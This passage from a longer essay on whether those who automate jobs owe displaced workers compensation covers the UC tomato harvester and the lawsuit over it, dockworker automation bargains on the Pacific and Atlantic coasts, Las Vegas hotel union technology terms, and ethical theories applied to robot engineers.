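The picker's long delay probably helped sharecroppers more than any of the safeguards. A family evicted in 1950 had a much better chance of finding work in Chicago than one evicted in 1937, during the Depression. But the brothers' principles had little to do with the delay. The machine needed more development, and then steel was diverted to the war. Growers also had less to gain from replacing workers at harvest because, as *Lessons from Cotton's Slow-Motion Robot* points out, they still needed people to thin and weed the cotton until they had good weedkillers.

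A longer delay might have done harm too. Picking was brutal work in a system that kept people in debt, and a developer who had stopped the mechanical picker would have helped to preserve both the work and the system. Once planters no longer needed a large supply of cheap labour, southern politicians also had less reason to oppose welfare programmes and civil rights laws.

If someone else would have built a picker anyway, International Harvester had a fair reason not to abandon its machine, and perhaps not to demand terms that would send every customer to a rival. That was still a poor reason to do nothing for the workers. Unlike the leasing terms, the Rusts' foundation asked nothing of growers, so it gave them no reason to buy from anyone else. A company can probably spend a twentieth of its profits on retraining without falling behind its rivals, though it couldn't give them all away. It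 can also support a law requiring every manufacturer to do the same. Anyone who thinks that competition wrongs nobody will reply that the company owed the workers nothing, but that reply doesn't depend on whether someone else would have built the machine.

Only the federal government could have set terms for every grower and manufacturer, and it could also have afforded to help half a million families. But according to Grove and Heinicke, it heavily subsidised and coordinated the mechanisation of cotton, while proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move never became law.

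## The tomato harvester lawsuit against the University of California

The federal government subsidised cotton mechanisation, but private inventors and companies built the pickers. In California, scientists at a public university designed a machine to harvest tomatoes and bred a tomato to suit it. Thousands of people lost their jobs, and in 1979 a group of farmworkers and campaigners sued. Their lawsuit was about how the university spent public money, which may give displaced workers a claim they wouldn't have against a private company.

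### A tougher tomato and a machine to pick it

These tomatoes go to canneries, which turn them into ketchup, sauce and paste. Until the mid-1960s, Mexican guest workers admitted under a government scheme called the Bracero programme did about 80% of the picking. *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015) describes how the plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen, both at the university's Davis campus, tried to build a machine to do this work. For more than a decade their colleagues laughed at them. The prototypes broke down when they hit clods of dirt, and the tomatoes split.

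Hand pickers can go over a field several times and take only the ripe fruit. The machine goes over it once, so the tomatoes have to ripen together, come off the stem easily and survive the handling. Hanna put those qualities ahead of flavour and produced a variety called VF-145. Other scientists at the university worked out how to plant it and tested a chemical to ripen it, according to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978), a pamphlet by two campaign groups. One of the groups, the California Agrarian Action Project, later brought the lawsuit, so the pamphlet gives one side of the dispute.

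In 1961, 25 machines picked about half of one percent of the state's crop, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*. Hand labour was still cheap. Congress ended the Bracero programme at the end of 1964. Growers bought 75 machines that year and 250 the next, and within five years machines were harvesting 95% of the crop, according to the farm economics magazine Choices (2012).

### Pickers, growers and prices

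About twelve people rode on each early harvester, pulling dirt and green fruit off a conveyor belt. Harvesting a ton of tomatoes this way took 2.9 hours of work, 60% less than by hand. Growers paid these sorters $1.40 an hour, less than the $1.65 that hand pickers had averaged, and the sorters could rest only when the machine stopped.

The usual estimate is that 32,000 pickers lost their jobs, though the plaintiffs later put the figure at 18,000. Some of those jobs had probably belonged to guest workers, who would have lost them anyway when the Bracero programme ended. The harvester also created work. Ruttan, in *Technical Change and Innovation in Agriculture*, notes that it helped California take much of the market from the Midwest and the East, so demand for tomato workers rose at first and fell only later. One economic simulation found that extra jobs in canneries and in collecting and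 moving the crop made up for much of the lost harvest work. But pickers who lost their jobs didn't necessarily get the new ones, and farm and cannery workers in Ohio, Indiana and New Jersey lost their jobs because of California's gains.

In the mid-1970s the sorters began to lose their jobs too. A Davis professor had been the first to put electronic colour sensors on farm machinery, and growers started buying equipment that separated green tomatoes from red ones. Flavio Martinez, a father of six, returned to a ranch where he had worked for eight years and found that the crew was being cut from 20 sorters to five. The equipment replaced an estimated 5,000 workers in the 1976 harvest, according to the pamphlet. Workers who kept their jobs took a pay cut of 25 cents an hour.

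Bernell Harlan, a grower, had 155 employees, many of whom had joined a United Farm Workers strike in 1974. He installed electronic sorters and kept 44 people. Harlan admitted that the machines cost more than hand sorting, but said they let him "get rid of the trouble makers". His customers got nothing better or cheaper, so the usual argument that competition wrongs nobody because customers benefit doesn't answer his workers' complaint.

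Small growers suffered too. The average grower had planted 45 acres, while a $25,000 harvester needed about 125 acres to pay for itself. Carlisle-Cummins reports that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years, and the pamphlet says 85% of 4,000 did so within ten. By another count, California had only 1,072 tomato growers in 1964, which would mean most of the decline came before the machines.

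People also disagree about whether shoppers gained. According to the pamphlet, the price of canned tomatoes rose by 111% in roughly a decade after 1964, while food prices in general rose by 90%. But canned tomatoes might have cost even more without the harvester. In the simulation, the harvester lowered the price growers received by about $7 to $20 a ton, after adjusting for inflation. Tomatoes are a small part of the cost of a can, so if canners and shops had passed on all of a $7.25-a-ton saving, the retail price would have fallen by 3%, or about a penny on a 30-cent can.

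### What it would have cost to repay the pickers

In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, the economists Schmitz and Seckler (1970) compared the harvester's yearly saving in harvest costs with the total that the university and private firms had spent on developing the machine and the tomato. The return was between 929% and 1,282% a year. At 1,000%, each dollar of research brought in $10 every year.

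That figure isn't comparable to interest on savings, because it ignores how long the researchers worked before anyone benefited. The economist Zvi Griliches had used the same method to find a 743% return on research into hybrid corn. If you count the years of waiting, the return on corn was 37% a year, which is still excellent.

Schmitz and Seckler then subtracted the wages that displaced workers had lost. They treated these as a loss that recurred every year, and concluded that the return would still have been "highly favorable" if the workers had received compensation. Figures from the time allow a rough check:

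1. If the machine saved 60% of the labour, a ton had taken 7.25 hours by hand. A good picker needed only about 5.3 hours.
2. At $1.65 an hour, pickers therefore earned between $8.75 and $12 a ton. The sorters earned about $4. The difference, $4.70 to $7.90, is what workers lost on each ton.
3. Growers saved about $7.25 a ton, and any compensation would have come out of that saving.

The table shows how much of the saving would have remained, and what a 1,000% return on the research would have shrunk to.

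| | If workers lost $4.70 a ton | If workers lost $7.90 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| Saving left with no repayment | $7.25 (1,000%) | $7.25 (1,000%) |
| Saving left after repaying half | $4.90 (680%) | $3.30 (460%) |
| Saving left after repaying everything | $2.55 (350%) | 65 cents short |

Growers could easily have repaid half the lost wages on either estimate. They could have repaid all of them on the lower estimate, but not quite on the higher one. These figures assume that pickers earned nothing else in the hours they lost. If even a fifth of those hours went to other work at similar pay, growers could have covered the rest. The harvester therefore very probably passed the test of potential compensation, which requires only that the winners gain enough to repay the losers, though it passed by a smaller margin than a 1,000% return suggests.

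The pickers received no compensation. Schmitz and Seckler explain that they weren't organised, so they didn't demand any. In *Marketing Efficiency and Equity*, Fuller, Eastman and Dewbre (1973) describe a smaller case. They had found that one cotton gin could do the work of six in part of New Mexico if farmers stored their cotton and the gin ran for a longer season. The research would return 579% in its first year. Compensating the gin workers would reduce this to 417%, and compensating the owners of the closed gins as well would reduce it to 254%. Fuller and colleagues thought compensation was unlikely, again because the losers weren't organised.

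Compensating the tomato pickers would also have been hard to administer. Many worked for several growers in a season and then moved on. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* notes that in most cases nobody identified those who had lost out.

Fuller and colleagues report that Schmitz and Seckler didn't think it was enough that growers could have compensated the workers. Anyone who recommends an uncompensated change because its gains exceed its losses is assuming that a dollar means as much to the person who gains it as to the person who loses it. Ruttan observes that the losers in this case were mostly poor and the winners relatively well off. Losing $500 could mean a winter of unpaid rent for a picker, while a large grower might hardly notice an extra $500, so a change whose gains exceed its losses in dollars can still do more harm than good.

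### Impact studies and payment before more research

As early as 1970, some researchers urged the government to train farmworkers for other jobs before machines displaced them, according to *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?* (Martin, 2024). By 1977 the university was running 29 mechanisation projects at two campuses, and public funds paid 93% of their cost.

That April, Michael Linfield of the United Farm Workers told a committee of the California Assembly that the state was "spending the taxpayers' money to put more people out of work". He asked for a halt to research that displaced labour until someone had studied its social effects and the state had arranged to compensate the workers. A university vice-president admitted to the committee that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying those effects. William Friedland, a sociologist at the Santa Cruz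 campus, had wanted to study a planned lettuce harvester, but the university wouldn't fund the work.

The Assembly added a clause to the university's budget requiring "social impact reports". The university lobbied hard against it, and legislators took it out. A separate bill would have taxed harvesting machines and their output to pay for longer unemployment benefits, training and help finding work. Legislators shelved it that year.

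Of the two halves of Linfield's demand, compensation is more practical than an impact study. In 1955 a study would probably have found that Hanna and Lorenzen's machine threatened nobody's job, since it didn't work and growers had plenty of cheap labour. A forecast would have been far more useful in 1964, when the machine was ready and the Bracero programme was ending. Compensation needs no forecast, because the state can set up a fund in advance and pay people only if they lose their work. A halt to research would also have delayed machines that spared people heavy work or displaced hardly anyone.

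### The lawsuit

The California Agrarian Action Project and a group of farmworkers, represented by a legal aid organisation, sued the university in 1979. They said that its emphasis on labour-saving machines had deprived workers of jobs and failed small farmers. They also accused some of the university's regents of holding interests in companies that benefited from the research, and argued that the research was an illegal gift of public money to private firms. By 1987 the plaintiffs had dropped these other claims or judges had dismissed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*.

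The remaining claim rested on the Hatch Act of 1887, under which the federal government helps pay for agricultural research stations in each state. The Act's stated purposes include "a sound and prosperous agriculture and rural life" and the welfare of consumers. The plaintiffs argued that the university had a duty to consider everyone Congress meant to help, but had instead served large farms, food processors and machinery makers. They wanted the court to make the university set up a procedure for checking whom its research would benefit.

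In November 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh agreed, holding that the university had to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers and that Congress also wanted the research to help consumers and support employment. He gave the university 90 days to produce a plan and told it to expect five years of annual progress reports. Federal money was only about $4 million of a $116 million programme, but it went into 528 of 1,327 projects, so the order could have affected a lot of research.

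The order would have done less for pickers than for farmers. A university that put small farmers first might have designed a cheap harvester for a 45-acre farm. This could have kept many growers in business, but the pickers would still have lost their jobs, and the order did not require anyone to compensate them.

The university appealed. It said that its work helped large and small farms as well as consumers, and that it should choose projects on scientific merit alone. It argued that academic freedom would suffer if it had to design research to suit particular groups. Its lawyer, Gary Morrison, warned that under such a requirement "research becomes politicized".

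The academic freedom objection has some merit. A court that can make scientists put small farmers first could later make them put somebody else first, and a legislature that dislikes climate research could use the same power. But academic freedom mainly protects what scholars study and conclude, and it doesn't entitle them to public money without questions about its effects. Growers were also already influencing the research. After 8,000 lettuce workers went on strike in 1970, lettuce growers gave the university $13,500 towards a mechanical picker. According to the pamphlet, the university gave professors little or no money for research staff and supplies, so they had to seek outside funding, and each donated dollar determined how the university did four dollars' worth of research. The pamphlet also cites a study at Davis which found that outside funders had the most influence on what research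 was done. If a growers' association can steer a project by paying for part of it, asking the same scientists to report on who might lose their jobs seems a fairly mild interference.

On 25 May 1989 the appeal court reversed Marsh's ruling. Low (1989), writing for the court in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, noted that the phrase "small family farmer" doesn't appear in the Hatch Act or its legislative history. Congress had passed other laws to help small farms, and the Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme, had approved the university's existing procedures. The court therefore had no basis for ordering new ones. It declined to debate national farm policy and didn't rule on whether academic freedom would have been a defence.

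The plaintiffs lost because Congress hadn't written the duty they relied on into the law, which leaves open whether it should have. The court didn't rule out that the harvester had harmed people, or that the university owed displaced workers something. Low pointed out that the trial court had never decided whether research paid for under the Act had injured anyone.

The lawsuit still had effects. According to Carlisle-Cummins, the bad publicity pushed the university into opening a centre for small farms in 1979, and a later campaign won state money for research on sustainable farming, though neither was for displaced pickers. Philip Martin, an economist at Davis, told Capital Public Radio that young engineers saw that working on labour-saving machines would not help their careers and "moved on to other things". In a report published by a group campaigning for less immigration, Martin also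 attributes the decline in research on these machines to a growing supply of farmworkers. If the lawsuit did slow the machines' development, it may have helped people who kept their jobs picking other crops, but it came years after the tomato pickers had lost theirs.

### Does public money create a duty?

Nye's point about AI research applies here, since the pickers' taxes helped to fund the machine that replaced them. But shoppers and growers also paid taxes. If paying tax gives people a claim on what the research yields, every taxpayer has one, and each picker's share would be tiny.

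A better argument is that a private company may look after its own interests within the law, but a government has to justify its spending to everyone it governs, including those who lose by it. Suppose the town council had taxed Thomson's lacemaker and paid the inventor to develop his lace machine. She could reasonably ask why it had spent public money on putting her out of business. The council couldn't answer that it had beaten her in fair competition, because it wasn't selling lace. If it answered that cheap lace was good for the town, she could reply that the town should then bear some of the cost.

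This strengthens Mill's case for helping displaced workers, since the state both allowed the change and paid for it. American law has sometimes reflected a similar idea. In 1962 Congress created extra benefits and retraining for workers who lost their jobs to imports after the government lowered tariffs.

Governments often harm people's trade without compensating them. A new bypass can ruin a roadside café, and the state normally pays for any land it takes but not for the lost customers. If it had to repay every such loss, it could build very little. The café's loss is a side effect, since drivers would save just as much time if the café survived. The tomato harvester, by contrast, saved money largely by replacing pickers, so their loss was part of the plan. A government that funds a project to reduce the need for certain workers can usually tell in advance roughly who they are, and it has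 a stronger duty to them than to the café owner.

It might also matter that someone else would have built the machine. Ruttan reports that some observers think Blackwelder, the Californian company that manufactured the harvester, would have had a fully effective one by the early 1970s without the university. If so, the pickers lost perhaps five or six years of work because of the public research, and the state owes them for those years at most. But the same reasoning reduces the benefit attributable to the research, because Schmitz and Seckler counted savings that continued indefinitely, and most of those would have come anyway. If the university says the job losses of 1980 would have happened without it, it can't take credit for that year's savings.

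Ruttan concludes instead that public money should seldom go to farm machinery, because private firms have enough reason to develop it. On that view, the state could avoid the problem by leaving such machines to the market. Displaced workers would then have no special claim on public funds, but they would still lose their jobs.

How far the argument applies to today's robots depends on how closely public funding was tied to the jobs they replace. In 2005 Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team that won a US Defense Department race for driverless vehicles, and he later headed the Google project that became Waymo. The department wanted military vehicles, though, and Google's parent company has since spent billions of dollars of its own. A taxi driver who loses fares is therefore closer to the café owner than to the pickers. A public grant to develop a fruit-packing robot would be much more like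 the harvester. The insurer's programmer is in the taxi driver's position, because public grants supported early research on neural networks but hardly any were given to replace programmers. The argument does not depend on whether the work is manual, so a government that paid for software to replace its own clerks would owe them what California owed the pickers.

The University of California is still involved in farm technology. In 2026, more than a dozen farmworkers and students protested at its Merced campus, where state officials were hosting foreign farm technology companies, according to Livinal in *Farmworkers, UC Merced students protest AgTech innovation as international leaders meet*. The year before, the state had allocated more than $9 million to develop this technology at the campus and a nearby college, which the state says is part of an effort to create jobs. Emelia Guzman, a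 farmworker from Madera, said she had seen fewer openings since the machines arrived and asked officials to "let the people continue working".

Many Californian growers now say they can't find enough workers, so new machines may displace fewer people than the harvester did. Compensation would then probably cost little, and having fewer people to compensate is a weak reason to refuse someone like Guzman if she loses her work. The state could meet Linfield's old demand without keeping the machines out. Setting aside 5% of the $9 million would provide $450,000, enough to give 90 displaced workers $5,000 each.

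## Dockworkers and hotel workers who bargained over machines

California's tomato pickers received nothing when machines replaced them, partly because they had no organisation to demand compensation. The state's dockworkers belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), which agreed in October 1960 to let employers bring labour-saving machines into ports along the American Pacific coast. In return, the employers paid $29 million and promised not to lay off any regular dockworker because of the changes.

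### What the union sold

Dockworkers then moved most cargo by hand, and they had won rules for handling it. Many loads hoisted onto a ship were limited to 2,100 pounds. Each hold had a crew of eight, four of whom usually rested while the others worked. Goods that arrived on a pallet had to come off it, touch the dock and go onto another pallet before anyone would load them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971) reports that employers complained such rules gave them the highest dock costs in the country. The union's leaders, headed by Harry Bridges, doubted they could resist new methods forever. As Keesling (1979) recounts in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, they decided in 1957 to let the employers buy out the rules.

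The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers set the weight of most loads, stop the double handling, and cut the crew in the hold to four when machines did the lifting. Employers could not overload individual workers or make the work unsafe, and the union could take disputes to an arbitrator.

The employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million from an earlier deal. A joint explanation by the two sides, printed in The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964), divides the yearly payment into two parts and gives a different reason for each:

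- *$3 million a year was the men's "share of the machine".* It paid for retirement, disability and death benefits. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 62 and collect $220 a month for three years, or work until 65 and take the same $7,920 as a lump sum.
- *$2 million a year was the price of the work rules*, which the explanation calls the men's "property rights". If machines left too little work, this money would top up pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week, or $111.65 in 1963. It would not cover a fall in trade.

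The promise of no layoffs relied mainly on attrition. The two sides had stopped registering new dockworkers in 1958, and deaths and retirements removed about 4% of the workforce each year. If work still ran short, they could make men retire at 62 on $320 a month. But the ports were busy, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the union no longer wanted the wage guarantee. In 1966 the two sides divided the $12.9 million set aside for it among eligible members, who each received $1,223.

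### What the employers saved

The employers saved much more than they paid. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts their savings under the first agreement at about $200 million, nearly $7 for each dollar they paid, but gives no source. Keesling's yearly figures give a lower estimate. In 1965 dockworkers handled 31% more cargo an hour than in 1960, and their labour cost $130 million. At the 1960 pace, the same work would have cost $170 million, so the employers saved about $40 million that year. The same calculation for 1961 to the middle of 1966 gives total savings of roughly $130 million, or $4.40 for each dollar paid. Carlsson's figure may be too high, or it may include the money saved when ships spent less time in port.

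The savings then grew much faster than the payments. A second agreement, in 1966, added $34.5 million over five years and raised the retirement payment to $13,000. Calculated the same way, employers' savings reached about $720 million by the end of 1970, compared with $63.5 million promised under both agreements. Keesling puts the total savings at nearly $4.1 billion by 1977.

These figures overstate what the employers gained, because they leave out the cost of the machines. Some of the work had also moved to members of another union, who packed and unpacked containers away from the docks. In the early years, much of the saving came from smaller crews and heavier sling loads, which dockworkers called "Bridges loads". In 1963 the union demanded more machines, and two years later an arbitrator ordered the employers to provide more forklifts and winches, according to Air Freight News (2023).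 So the fund was partly paying men to work harder, although its stated purpose was to compensate them for machines.

### The men who had no share

Only fully registered dockworkers, known as A men, could benefit from the fund. B men and casuals ranked below them. B men took the jobs that A men didn't want and paid union dues but had no vote, while employers hired casuals by the day. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, estimates that B men, casuals and men who became A men after 1960 moved nearly half the cargo, though none of them had a share in the fund. Weir was a B man who had lost his job and was fighting the union over it, so his estimate may be biased, but the agreement itself limits the benefits to men who were already fully registered.

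According to the joint explanation, the two sides had agreed to protect the regular men by giving everyone else less work. A casual worker who used to get three days' work a week might now get one, and this didn't count as a layoff because he had no permanent job. The promise that no regular man would lose his job was therefore kept partly by taking work from men with less security and lower pay.

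According to the same explanation, men who registered later could not share the money for the work rules because they "were not party to the bargain". That is a fair reason to exclude someone who first came to the docks in 1964, but a poor one to exclude a B man who was already working there in 1960 and was left out of the bargain only because the union gave him no vote.

In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men from the docks. According to Weir, more than 80% of them were Black, and the hearings were secret. The historian Lim writes that they lost their jobs without just cause and spent 17 years in a legal fight with the union and the employers.

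Many A men disliked the agreement too, and over a third voted against it. Some younger ones called it an "old man's contract" because so much of the money went to people about to retire. The writer Eric Hoffer, who worked on the San Francisco docks, said his generation had no right to "sell for money" conditions that an earlier one had won.

The number of A and B men fell by 15% between 1960 and the start of 1971. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where a different union resisted the new methods for longer, dockworker numbers fell by 35% between 1960 and 1970, according to figures compiled by the ILWU's former research director. This suggests resisting machines doesn't necessarily save jobs, but the comparison is imperfect because growing trade with Asia was bringing more cargo to the Pacific ports.

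### Limiting the machines instead

The union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), still takes a harder line. When its members struck in October 2024, it was "steadfastly against" any automation, full or partial, that would hurt existing jobs, according to Fortune (2024). They returned to work after three days with an agreement on wages, and the two sides reached a deal on automation in January. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, gCaptain reports. It covers 24,000 employees, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and runs until September 2030.

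The top hourly wage will rise in steps from $39 to $63. The rules on machines are in USMX's *Master Contract* (2024), named after the employers' group that signed it:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use container-handling equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". They may not operate the cranes that load and unload ships by remote control.
- An employer who wants other new technology must negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and after that it goes to an arbitrator.
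- New cranes for stacking containers in the yard may run by remote control, but each needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.
- A terminal that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for local dockworkers. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The dockworkers' previous contract barred partly automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing, which reads like a veto. Under the new contract, an arbitrator can decide instead. That is less strict than the "full protections against automation" that Harold Daggett, the union's president, said the contract gives, according to The Maritime Executive. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers promised one extra job for each partly automated crane, but that such a crane still needs fewer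 people than an ordinary one. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 of these cranes to the 116 it has.

The employers had argued in USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that tight restrictions would make ports less efficient and hold back growth in union jobs. During the strike, the economics writer Noah Smith objected that banning automation could have wider economic consequences, according to EconoTimes' *2024 U.S. Port Strike Put Automation Ban Alongside Wage Talks* (2026). The usual economic argument is that costly dock labour raises prices for buyers of imported goods, and that people who would have worked on the docks end up in less productive jobs. An older National Academies report found that crews at ILA ports were two to three times as large as in most of the world, and that terminals there had no savings to pass on to customers.

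The wage rise alone costs fairly little per person. If all 24,000 employees worked 2,000 hours a year at the top rate, they would earn about $1.15 billion more in the contract's last year than before it began, or roughly $3.40 for each American. The cost of restricting machines is harder to estimate because it depends on which machines the ports would otherwise have bought and how well they would have worked.

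Even so, restricting machines can waste money that compensating workers would not. Suppose new cranes would save a terminal $10 million a year and cost its dockworkers $4 million a year in wages. If the union blocks the cranes, the $6 million difference is lost every year. If the terminal buys them and pays the workers $5 million a year, the terminal gains $5 million a year, the workers gain $1 million, and shippers may be charged less.

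The union could reasonably reply that it can enforce a promise of future payments only while its members can still stop the port. A small number of workers may be enough to do that. In November 2026 about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach, 2% of the workforce there, could have disrupted terminals that handle more than half of those ports' cargo, according to employers quoted in MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). They reached a tentative deal within two weeks, as reported in gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026). But if a terminal runs without workers, the union has no labor to withhold. This may be why the ILA made some concessions on partly automated cranes but kept its ban on full automation.

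The ILA also has a long-standing payment like the one Atlanta's drivers want from robotaxis. Since 1960 employers have paid a royalty of up to $1 a ton on cargo in containers that union members didn't pack, and they added similar charges in the 1970s. Part of the money goes to dockworkers as extra pay. The 1960 royalty is still $1 a ton, but inflation has removed about nine-tenths of its value. A $1 fee per robotaxi ride would also lose value unless it rose with prices.

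### Notice and severance in Las Vegas

In Las Vegas, hotel workers did not try to keep machines out. Their union, Culinary Workers Union Local 226, first won a right to advance notice of new technology in 2018. In November 2023 it strengthened its terms in five-year contracts with Caesars, MGM Resorts and Wynn Resorts, which cover more than 35,000 workers, according to Fortune (2023). Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* (2023) gives the union's account of what they provide:

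- six months' notice before an employer introduces new technology, and a say in choosing prototypes and suppliers;
- training for any worker whom the technology affects;
- for anyone who loses a job to it, $2,000 for each year of service and six more months of health and pension benefits.

The terms cover robots as well as software. The union's leader, Ted Pappageorge, explains in Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers, there's still work* that they also apply if a system does no harm at first but later learns enough to eliminate jobs. This matters because an employer may not know what a machine will eventually be able to do.

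A Las Vegas room cleaner with ten years' service would receive $20,000 in severance. The airport cleaner, who earned $640 a week, left with a month's pay, which was less than $2,800. The insurer's programmer also left with a month's pay, so the Las Vegas cleaner is better protected, relative to her wage, than he is. But severance only helps people who are dismissed, and a hotel can also cut jobs by not replacing cleaners who leave.

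The contracts are due for renewal in 2028. Pappageorge said in 2026 that the union had used the contracts' technology terms "multiple times every month" since 2023, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. Using them could mean asking for notice or training as well as severance, so this frequency doesn't show how many people have lost jobs.

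### Does a bargain show what employers owe?

The Pacific dockworkers had a weaker case for compensation than the cotton pickers in almost every way. They earned more, had pensions and had a large say in how machines were introduced, and no regular dockworker was laid off. Yet a dockworker who retired in 1965 after 25 years could collect $7,920, while a cotton picker replaced by a machine that year got nothing. The dockworkers could shut down the ports, and the employers were paying them not to. For each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650, about one day's share of $5 million a year. Pappageorge likewise told the Las Vegas Sun that the hotel workers' readiness to strike had been "critical".

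Cotton pickers lacked this bargaining power because growers could easily replace them and Congress had left farmworkers out of the 1935 law that protects the right to organise. App drivers can stop work by switching off the app, but other drivers or robotaxis will take the fares. In most of the country, app drivers also have no legal right to bargain as a group.

In the earlier crane example, if the dockworkers can keep the cranes out, they will accept no less than the $4 million a year they stand to lose, and the terminal will pay no more than the $10 million it saves, so they will settle somewhere in between. If the terminal can install the cranes without their agreement, it will probably pay nothing. The dockworkers lose $4 million in either case, so whatever the terminal owes them can't depend on whether they can block the cranes.

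So the cotton pickers' failure to get any money is not evidence that they were owed nothing, and a $9 million settlement would not show that the terminal owed that amount. But successful bargains do show that employers can sometimes afford to compensate the workers they replace, though they often say they can't. On the Pacific coast, employers paid and still saved several times as much.

A bargain also reflects only the losses of people who take part in it. The regular dockworkers and their employers both benefited from the 1960 agreement, but casual dockworkers lost work because of it. If workers could refuse a deal and everyone it harmed had a vote, the agreed price would be reasonably good evidence of what is fair. Workers could have refused the 1960 agreement, but the casuals it harmed had no vote.

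The two reasons the union and employers gave for the payments have different implications for other workers. If the money was payment for giving up work rules, only workers who had such rules could claim it, and a cotton picker had nothing similar to give up. But the dockworkers had won their rules by striking in the 1930s, so their "property" came from their power. If the money was a share of the machine, the reason for paying it was that people should get part of what a machine saves by taking over their work. That reason applies to B men, cotton pickers and the insurer's programmer as well as to the regular dockworkers, although the fund paid only the regular dockworkers.

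Someone who thinks competition wrongs nobody can say that the union had something to sell and got a good price, and that the employers owed it nothing until they signed. This view is consistent and explains the payments better than any theory about who deserved them. On this view, once an employer has signed, its workers have a different kind of claim from other workers, because it made them a promise. But that claim doesn't depend on their work being manual. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months.

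### Whether high pay weakens the claim

Full-time registered workers on the Pacific docks earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). The association represents employers, who have an interest in making dock pay look generous, and the figure leaves out casuals and anyone paid for fewer than 2,000 hours. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, someone who started in October 2026 earns $30 an hour and may not get full-time work. A new worker who gets 800 hours a year, the minimum that counts towards a higher rate, earns $24,000.

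High pay weakens some of the grounds for compensation. A dockworker who has earned $200,000 a year for a decade has had the chance to save, so losing the job is less likely to ruin her. She could also accept the risks of the market, which Endörfer doubts people without savings can do. She may still lose more in dollars than a cleaner would, because few other jobs would pay her nearly as much. But if a government had limited money for displaced workers, it should probably help the cleaner first.

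Part of the dockworkers' pay is also compensation for automation, received in advance. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), the union gave Pacific employers the right to automate terminals in 2008 "in return for substantial benefits". A registered dockworker who has received those benefits since then has less reason to ask for more when the machines arrive. A casual worker who has waited years for registration has received much less, and the job may be gone before his turn comes.

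## What robot engineers owe, and whether robots should be taxed

The dockworkers and hotel workers bargained with the employers who used the machines, not with the people who designed them. An engineer at a robot company has usually not met the workers whose jobs the robot will do. Marshall (2023), in *A Roboticist's Guide to the Engineering Ethics of Job Automation*, asks what that engineer still owes those workers.

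### Three moral theories and a job-replacing robot

Marshall, who teaches robotics, asks whether it is right to develop new technology that replaces jobs, and whether it is right to use existing technology to do so. Marshall thinks automation does workers more harm than good in the economy as it now works. The evidence includes a finding that a new robot displaces nearly twice as many jobs in a country's poorer regions as in its richer ones.

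Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, asks what a person of good character would do. Marshall picks out courage, truthfulness and ambition, each of which a person can have too much or too little of. A truthful roboticist considers the drawbacks of automation as well as its benefits. One who wants success regardless of the harm to others is too ambitious. Good character also requires prudence, the ability to foresee the consequences of a choice. Marshall concludes that an engineer with these virtues will avoid work that replaces people's jobs except in extraordinary circumstances, and may campaign for policies that protect workers.

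The virtues alone don't establish that conclusion. A truthful and prudent engineer who designed the mechanical arm on a refuse truck would know that it puts some of the crew out of work and spares others serious back injuries. Being courageous as well wouldn't help her decide which effect matters more.

Immanuel Kant's test for an action is whether everyone could act on the principle behind it. Making false promises fails the test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe a promise. Marshall applies the test to the principle "I will work to create technology that eliminates jobs". If everyone followed this principle, all jobs would disappear, including the robot engineer's, so the principle defeats itself. But Marshall admits that the engineer could just as accurately describe the principle as creating technology that makes its owners richer, and that principle passes.

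Marshall therefore turns to a version of the test in which the principle has to work as a law of nature. Marshall argues that no species could live by a practice that impoverishes most of its members, and that job-replacing technology widens inequality. So roboticists have a duty not to develop such technology where there is no universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or something similar. On this argument, applying existing technology is permissible because today's machines can't eliminate every job.

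This is a strange place to draw the line. It means that a researcher whose better gripper might displace a packer in 2040 does wrong, but an engineer who sets up scrubbers for an airport that will dismiss its cleaner next month does not. The argument about inequality also depends on consequences, which Kant thought irrelevant. His demand that we never treat people merely as a means seems more useful. By that standard, a manager who falsely tells tailors that the cameras are for training new staff does wrong, whatever effects the robots later have.

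Utilitarianism judges an action by the happiness it produces, and Marshall explains that the quality and probability of that happiness count as well as the amount. In the office block example, the owner gained $150,000 a year by replacing ten cleaners, who lost $80,000 between them. Measured in dollars, the engineer who built the robots did more good than harm. But if a dollar matters twice as much to a cleaner as to the owner, the cleaners' loss is equivalent to a $160,000 loss for him, and the engineer did more harm than good. If someone compensates the cleaners, the good outweighs the harm again.

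On both the duty-based and the utilitarian argument, what an engineer may build depends partly on how society treats the people the technology displaces. Neither argument depends on the work being manual, so the engineers who built the insurer's coding system face the same questions.

### "Someone else will build it" and other replies

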